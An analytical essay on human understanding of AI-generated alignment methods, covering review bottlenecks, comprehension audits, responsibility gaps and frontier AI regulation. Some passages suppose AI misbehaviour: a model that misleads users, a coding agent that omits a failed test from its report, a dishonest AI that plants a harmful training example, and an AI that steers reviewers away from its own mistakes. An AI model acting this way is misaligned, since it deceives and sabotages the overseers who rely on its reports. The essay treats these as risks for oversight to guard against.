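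Simplification is the remedy most likely to improve people's understanding. People remove parts of the method until they can explain what is left. Alpöge's disorderly Riemann code shrank enormously this way, because a kernel would have rejected any version that no longer worked. A training method has no kernel, so each removal has to be tested with a training run. The best deception recipe from the August experiment mixes six kinds of example, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. At half an hour each, trying them all would take 32 hours on one processor. That is feasible for a model with two billion parameters but not for one of the largest.

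### Can a better successor simply rebuild it?

Someone could object that all this is unnecessary, since the AI that inherits a method will usually be more capable than the one that invented it. It doesn't need to recover the old theory if it can build a better one. Software companies have long coped with code whose authors have left, and AI makes replacing such code much cheaper. On this view, it is a waste to spend weeks of staff time reaching grade 5 on a method that the laboratory will replace within a year.

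AI can repair or replace many methods that humans don't understand. For example, if a method reduces flattery, the laboratory can measure flattery well, keep the old model in service, and let the new one search for a replacement method.

The argument fails if the old method did something the tests don't check. The rule about q might also have been preventing a failure that nobody tested for, and a replacement that passes the same tests could allow that failure. Rebuilding takes days, which is too slow if the failure does its harm in hours. The laboratory can then return to an older model, unless it has published the new model's weights.

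The problem is most serious when the successor's honesty depends on the method. If the team asks the new model to repair the rule about q, the team is relying on a model that misleads users in 8% of tests to fix the cause of that behaviour. The team could ask the older model, which was trained while the rule still worked, but that model may not be capable enough to understand its successor. A person at grade 5 could make the repair without trusting either model.

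## How much time does it cost to insist on understanding?

People need time to reach the higher grades of understanding, and AI has sped up the invention of methods far more than it has sped up reading about them. The following numbers are invented for illustration. An alignment project takes 100 working days, 80 to produce a method and 20 for people to understand it. If AI makes production k times faster, and people still need a share f of the original reading time, the project takes

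80 ÷ k + 20 × f

days. These are the results when production becomes 50 times faster:

| Case | Production (days) | Understanding (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| AI, and people understand everything | 1.6 | 20 | 21.6 | 4.6 |
| AI, and good explanations halve the reading | 1.6 | 10 | 11.6 | 8.6 |
| AI, and people need to understand only a fifth | 1.6 | 4 | 5.6 | about 18 |
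| AI, and nobody tries to understand | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 62.5 |

A project that takes 100 days without AI might spend 80 on producing a solution and 20 on understanding it. If AI makes production 50 times faster but understanding still takes 20 days, the project takes 21.6 days, and understanding accounts for 93% of that time. Making production 500 times faster would only reduce the total to 20.2 days. With the 50-fold speedup, a team that insists on understanding finishes 4.6 times as fast as it did without AI, but a rival that skips understanding finishes in 1.6 days, 13.5 times as fast as the careful team.

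Understanding may also take longer than the 20 days, since people learn less about a method when an AI builds it for them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and, on average, saved no significant time. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports that, near the end of work on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude moved faster than Levent Alpöge could absorb, and that he had to catch up afterwards to teach the steps in seminars. If understanding took 40 days instead of 20, the project would take 41.6 days, and the speed-up would fall to 2.4.

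### What happens to review when output grows

The best measurements come from software companies, where a colleague normally reviews each proposed change, called a pull request, before it goes into the program. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at that company from January 2024 to April 2026.

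Output per developer roughly doubled by April 2026, and the total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. They handled the increase mostly by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

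| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

This happened when output had only tripled, far short of the illustration's fiftyfold increase. But He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not seem to need more bug fixes. That is some evidence that a company can read less without harm. However, these measures miss bugs that take a long time to appear, and a fault in customer-support software is usually easier to notice than a model that has learned to mislead people.

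Other developers report the same pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones had become common. AI researchers face this pressure too. *Comprehension Audits* found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026 that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

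In mathematics, machines now check proofs, and they are getting faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a proof assistant could check. By November, Anthropic said the same work took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. People have not sped up in the same way. OpenAI's two manuscripts on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis date from 30 September and 5 October. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) reports that on 22 October the mathematician Alexander Dunn believed the second was correct, but he and others were still reviewing it. Dunn had an unusual head start, because the work used techniques that he and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed.

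### Making understanding cheaper

Radziwiłł's half-page summary of OpenAI's 49-page argument, which Superinteressante reported, is the most striking shortcut. It cuts the reading by a factor of about 100, though probably only for specialists who already know the methods. The ideas were also familiar, which helped. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford remarks that the argument uses many things people had "toyed with" but not put together. His first impression of the full Riemann proof was different, so that proof may be harder to condense.

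Someone still has to understand the long version before writing the short one, but only once. Suppose ten people each need to understand a method that takes 20 days to study. Studying it separately would take them 200 days in total. If one of them studies it for 20 days and then writes an explanation that the others can each absorb in a day, the total study time is 29 days.

Readers of the Riemann proof can now choose how much of it to study. On 2 December Olga Holtz, of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. MeteoWeb reports that she left out the computational detail to show the main mechanism, though the same report mistakes Alpöge's joke about a 250,000-page write-up for fact. Michael Rubinstein has explained the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz. A central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must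 be highly divisible but cannot be very large. Loosely, this is like a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 but smaller than 1,000, which can only be zero.

At a hypothetical pace of ten pages a day, a reader would finish Holtz's note in an afternoon, Rubinstein's longer 265-page guide in over five weeks, and the longest write-up, at 1,687 pages, in about eight months. Because kernels have already checked the steps, Holtz's note can give a reader some of grade 4 (the reason the proof works) without grade 3 (each step checked), and a mistake in the note would not make the theorem false.

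A short explanation of a training method has no such protection, so the team has to test it by using it to predict the result of a new experiment. If the experiment takes half a day and the explanation saves ten days of reading, the team still saves nine and a half days.

### Studying only what safety depends on

Laboratories can also study fewer methods, or fewer parts of each. One person would need about 128 working years to understand all 1,601 methods from Anthropic's August experiment if each took 20 days, so it would make sense for a laboratory to study only the few it intended to use.

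Within a method, the choice should depend on what a fault could cause and whether anything else would reveal it. A part needs close reading if a fault there would make the method look better than it is, or if many later results depend on it. The invented method for training coding agents to report their failures shows how this works:

| Part of the method | How a fault would come to light | What people should do |
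| --- | --- | --- |
| Training schedule | The held-out score gets worse | Rely on the test |
| Overlap between training and test tasks | A short program can compare the two | Read the program |
| Scoring code | Probably nothing, since every method would get a wrong score | Read every line |
| Labels on the 2,400 examples | A reader notices a swapped label | Read a random sample |
| What the model learned from the data | The model fails in a new kind of situation | Compare explanations and design a test to separate them |

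Checking a random sample of 240 labels instead of all 2,400 cuts the reading time from 120 hours to 12. If 45 labels are wrong, the sample has about a 99% chance of including at least one, and the team would then know to read the rest. But if a dishonest AI planted a single harmful example, the sample would include it only 10% of the time. Sampling therefore works well against common mistakes, but a team that suspects sabotage should read everything that a saboteur could use.

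The work in the last row of the table is the hardest to shorten, because reading the labels is not enough to answer the question. A laboratory that reads only a fifth of the material should spend much of the time it saves on that question.

Reviewers' attention doesn't always go where it is most needed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Developers who owned little of the code they were changing got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. That saves time, but an AI that chooses what people read can also steer them away from its own mistakes, so people should choose part of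 the sample themselves, at random.

*Comprehension Audits*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, turns selection into a formal procedure. Independent auditors choose some of a laboratory's work, such as a change to a training recipe, either at random or because it is important, new or apparently unreviewed. The people responsible then answer questions about it without AI help, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Between them, they must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the process they followed, and be familiar with the results. They do not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does. Staff could therefore pass with most of grade 3 and little of grade 4.

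If p is the share of work that would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits catch at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure and take about 26 hours of meetings. If only 5% would fail, the laboratory needs 90 audits for the same chance. Staff would need much more time to stay able to pass the audits than they would spend in the meetings.

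Terence Tao has suggested a similar standard for mathematics. He argued at a Stanford symposium in spring 2026 that the right measure of a proof is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026).

### Should safety work wait for people to catch up?

The main reason not to wait for human understanding is the race Carlsmith describes between AI capabilities and safety, which safety research would probably lose if it moved only as fast as people can read. In the illustration, a team that skips understanding can finish 67 methods in 108 days, while a team that insists on full understanding finishes five in the same time. If most of the 67 are sound, the less careful team may end up with the safer model. If it releases a dangerous one, the careful team's caution will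 not have protected the public.

People inside the labs described this pressure in 2026. In the informal poll mentioned earlier, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would rather lose staff than their AI tools. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote that there was "really no choice" but to have another copy of the company's Astra model read what the first had produced. *Comprehension Audits* quotes the remark as a warning.

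Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield want development to stop when people do not understand the work. Under their proposal, a failed audit stops development of the work and pauses the release of any system that depends on it, and repeated failures suspend the responsible unit's right to release anything. They argue that an audit gives a definite result, whereas a laboratory cannot tell when to stop from other measures of automation, such as how much faster experiments run. They also hold that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, so a human signature alone should not let development continue.

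*Comprehension Audits* lists two other proposals for slowing development, both from 2026, that don't depend on whether staff understand their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed capability checkpoints. Lifland and colleagues proposed limits on computing power and a mandatory delay before a new model may do AI research. Tao raised a related concern about mathematics in October, when he called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" harmful to the field's long-term health, as The Indian Express reports in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

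Requiring understanding has a weakness as a brake on AI progress, because how hard a method is to understand doesn't determine how dangerous it is. A team could fully understand a simple training recipe that produces a dangerous model, or spend months on a complicated one that does no harm. *Comprehension Audits* reports a similar worry from a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk of runaway AI progress.

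The argument about rivals depends heavily on which work has to wait. A rule that applied only to alignment methods would be the worst choice, since work on more capable models could speed up 62.5 times while safety work sped up 4.6 times. The audits avoid this by covering all research and development, so new ways to make models more capable would also have to pass. A laboratory can also add a promising method to its existing safeguards while people study the method, as long as the laboratory does not remove any safeguards or give the model more freedom.

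Rivals could still ignore the rule. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed outside auditors, but when *Comprehension Audits* appeared in October, neither had proposed a level of automation at which it would limit development. The paper allows for a regulator to oversee the audits, and that regulator could bind every laboratory in its own country but not those elsewhere. A laboratory acting alone would have to weigh the delay against its lead over its rivals. Studying only the fifth of the material that safety depends on would cut the delay from 20 days per project to four.

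## Who answers for a method that no one understands?

A laboratory that studies only the parts of a method that safety depends on will release models whose training nobody on its staff can fully explain. If such a model harms people, they may want an explanation, compensation, or a penalty for whoever was at fault. Accountability can mean any of these, but they require different amounts of understanding of the method.

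Suppose a bank uses a coding agent trained with the invented method to report its own failures. The agent leaves a failed test out of its report, and the bank's new software charges thousands of customers twice.

| What the laboratory might owe | What somebody has to understand |
| --- | --- |
| Its reasons for using the method | The claim and its assumptions (grade 1), and what the tests could miss |
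| An account of why this report left out the failure | Usually the reason the method works (grade 4) |
| Compensation | Nothing about the method, only that the model caused the loss |
| A penalty, such as a fine or a dismissal | What the person knew about the risk, or which rule they broke (often grade 1) |

The laboratory can honestly say that it used the method because misleading reports became much rarer in its tests. It can also compensate the customers without understanding the method, as an insurer pays for hail damage. But it can't tell the bank why this report was wrong, or whether the next one will be.

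### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we can't justly blame anyone for what some machines do. To be responsible for an outcome, a person must have control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary product transfers this control to the user through the operating manual. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible because no user expects candles to do that.

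Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings. Matthias adds that a statistical guarantee that 97% of elevators run almost perfectly doesn't help us decide who is responsible for the one that failed.

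Matthias thought the problem was worse when a program writes other programs, because this puts a layer of machine-made code between the programmer and the product. An automated alignment researcher adds one such layer when it writes the training recipe, and the trained model is another. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

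The most direct reply is that somebody chose to use the machine. A research director who approves a method controls the approval even if she doesn't control the model. She knows the most important fact, that nobody can say when the method will fail, and she could have waited. She therefore meets Matthias's own conditions for responsibility, at least for the decision. He partly accepts this in a footnote, where he allows that we might blame a manufacturer for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but he adds that there may have been no safe alternative. A laboratory usually has a safe alternative, because it can keep its old safeguards while people study the new method.

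This reply makes the director responsible for taking a risk, which may be a lesser responsibility than being responsible for the harm. If two directors approve equally opaque methods on equally good evidence and only one fails, it seems wrong to blame one director much more than the other. The reply also applies only if she knew the method was opaque. If she had read a persuasive explanation written by the AI, she might sincerely have believed that her staff understood the method.

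Other philosophers hold that we settle responsibility before the machine acts, because whoever lets a machine act on their behalf accepts responsibility for what it does. That is a good basis for deciding who pays for a failure, but it doesn't give us anyone who can explain it. Still others distinguish several gaps in responsibility, since a person can be free of blame and still owe the public an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that after a failure people expect an account of what happened, and that complexity makes it harder to work out who was responsible. We can close the gaps in payment and blame by agreeing on a rule, but only someone who understands the failure can explain it.

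### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people usually find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. The operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor because they thought it had too much water. No gauge showed the reactor's water level directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Newspapers still blamed human error.

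Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Airbus knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but hadn't yet done so on this aircraft. The pilots made a basic error, which Elish doesn't dispute. But she points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so any failure after that can only be the pilot's.

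An alignment reviewer could easily end up in the same position. Suppose an employee has to approve 100 AI-written training recipes a week, and one of them later causes harm. She didn't choose the tests, the workload or the release date, but she signed the approval. The laboratory can say that its process worked as designed and that she failed to follow it.

Elish doesn't think operators always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault. The technicians escaped most of the blame, partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that laboratories should investigate before they name a culprit, which they can do only if they have kept records.

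### A company as author

Mathematicians have had a similar dispute over the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, all of which name "OpenAI" as the author. Proofs and Prompts published an objection by Benjamin Friedman, who calls it highly unusual for a company to be the author of a mathematical article. He thinks OpenAI left out its mathematicians' names to show off its product. He is more troubled that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before other mathematicians could check the manuscripts.

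In May, OpenAI listed itself as the sole author of a paper on a problem of Paul Erdős. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, said the whole company had achieved the result and it would be wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) accepts this for that paper. It also explains that an AI can't be listed in the company's place, because most publishers don't allow AI tools as authors. The tools can't take responsibility for the work.

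OpenAI gave a further reason when it presented another set of results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It argued that naming human authors for an AI-generated proof would misrepresent how the proof came about. It also said of the proofs that "we take responsibility for their correctness". The Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics affirms the "humanity of authorship", but Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reports that several mathematicians refused to sign it because they thought an AI that produces a valid proof can deserve the credit.

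Both sides have a point, because an author's name gives credit and also tells readers whom to ask. OpenAI is right that a false byline would credit the wrong people. But a company can take responsibility only in some ways. It can withdraw a paper, as OpenAI did with three of the 722, and its reputation can suffer, but it can't answer a question about a step in a proof unless someone who works there understands that step. Levent Alpöge put his own name to the Riemann proof, so people knew whom to question, and he later had to learn the steps well enough to teach them.

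A laboratory could name the AI as the source of a training method and a staff member as the person who answers questions about it.

### What the law requires

By December 2026, the European Union and three American states had adopted rules on how developers of the most capable models must document their safety measures. The question here is whether these rules require developers to explain why a measure works or only to show that it does.

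The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign it must report to the European Commission's AI Office on their most capable models, justify their judgement that the remaining risks are acceptable, and describe foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. This comes closest to requiring an explanation of why a training method works, but a developer could probably justify its judgement with test results and a wide safety margin instead.

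Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois law requires a large developer to publish a framework that sets out the capabilities it considers dangerous, the measures it takes against them, and how it makes sure the framework is "actually implemented" (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, "together with a justification".

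That justification is for the change, so a developer that replaced an old method with an AI-found one could point out that the new method did better in tests. None of these law firms describes a duty to explain why a safeguard works.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main thing the developer has to show | Compulsory independent audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Why it judges the remaining risks acceptable | No yearly compliance audit |
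| California, SB 53 | In force | That it has a safety framework and follows it | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Adopted, in force from January 2027 | Much the same | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Adopted, in force from January 2027 | Much the same | Every year from 2028 |

The audit applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It tests whether a developer keeps its own promises, so a developer that promised little could pass easily. The law firm Akerman compares the approach to American securities law, under which a company must disclose the facts and investors decide whether the shares are any good.

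The Illinois law provides for sanctions but not compensation. According to a leaflet by the software distributor Carahsoft, fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% and 0.6% of revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, so the bank's customers would have to sue under another law.

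### OpenAI's safety cases

Engineers in other industries often have to make a safety case, which gives reasons as well as results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments about using a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them for AI, on the grounds that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

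OpenAI took up the idea on 28 September 2026, after the summer's security incidents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any leading reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities bring new complications and the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match. The guidelines cover this kind of training but not the model's release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

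Under the proposal, several senior leaders review the safety case for a training run, and each can veto the run. The reviewers include a head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The leaders in charge of the run also answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This avoids the worst of the crumple zone, because responsibility falls on people who can stop the run and not on whoever was on duty. But the reviewers may all rely on the same safety case, and if it contains a false assumption, they may all miss it.

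In November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both groups belong to OpenAI, so the arrangement gives outsiders no right to question anyone.

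*Automation collapse* implies that a safety case for a method nobody can explain can still rest on tests, if the laboratory understands those tests well. OpenAI's leaders have since put more weight on this kind of evidence. On 1 December InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a capability limit. For the first limit, the main test would be how well people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce this requirement.

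### Who pays, who vouches and who checks

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. The usual alternative is negligence, which requires showing that the company was careless. Under that rule, if no laboratory understands its training methods, any one of them may look no more careless than the rest, and the bank's customers may get nothing.

Strict liability can also give a laboratory a reason to study its methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a method has a 5% chance of causing $400 million of harm, and that studying it would cut this to 2% but delay a release at a cost of $10 million. Expected damages fall from $20 million to $8 million, so the study saves $12 million and is worth doing. If victims can prove what happened only half the time, the saving is $6 million and the laboratory will skip the study. Strict liability therefore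 works poorly for deception that victims never notice. It also fails when the damages from a disaster exceed the laboratory's assets.

The EU extended no-fault liability for defective products to software in a 2024 directive, and gave member states until December 2026 to apply it. A victim normally has to prove that the product was defective, but a court can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it. The maker therefore bears some of the legal risk when its product is hard to understand. In most cases, though, the maker can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A laboratory might try that defence for a method that no human understands.

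Strict liability doesn't require anyone to give reasons for relying on a method, so a laboratory also needs a named person who vouches for it. She can certify what the method is supposed to achieve, under which conditions, which checks it passed and what those checks could miss, but she can't honestly certify that an opaque method is safe. An aviation engineer similarly signs that a component meets its written requirements. Her certification takes grade 1 understanding of the method and a much better understanding of the tests. The laboratory has to give her the time to do the work and the power to refuse, so that she doesn't become a crumple zone, blamed for failures she couldn't prevent. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois make developers identify responsible contacts, but a contact may only forward the regulator's letters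 without vouching for the method.

An independent auditor can check whether the person who signed for a method understands it. Under the Illinois law, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, though the developer still hires the auditor. The auditor only has to compare what the developer did with what it promised. The comprehension audits that Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose would go further by questioning the staff. An auditor could ask the person who signed for the reporting method whether it would work on an agent whose tasks leave no log. If she doesn't know that it wouldn't, she didn't understand the claim she signed.
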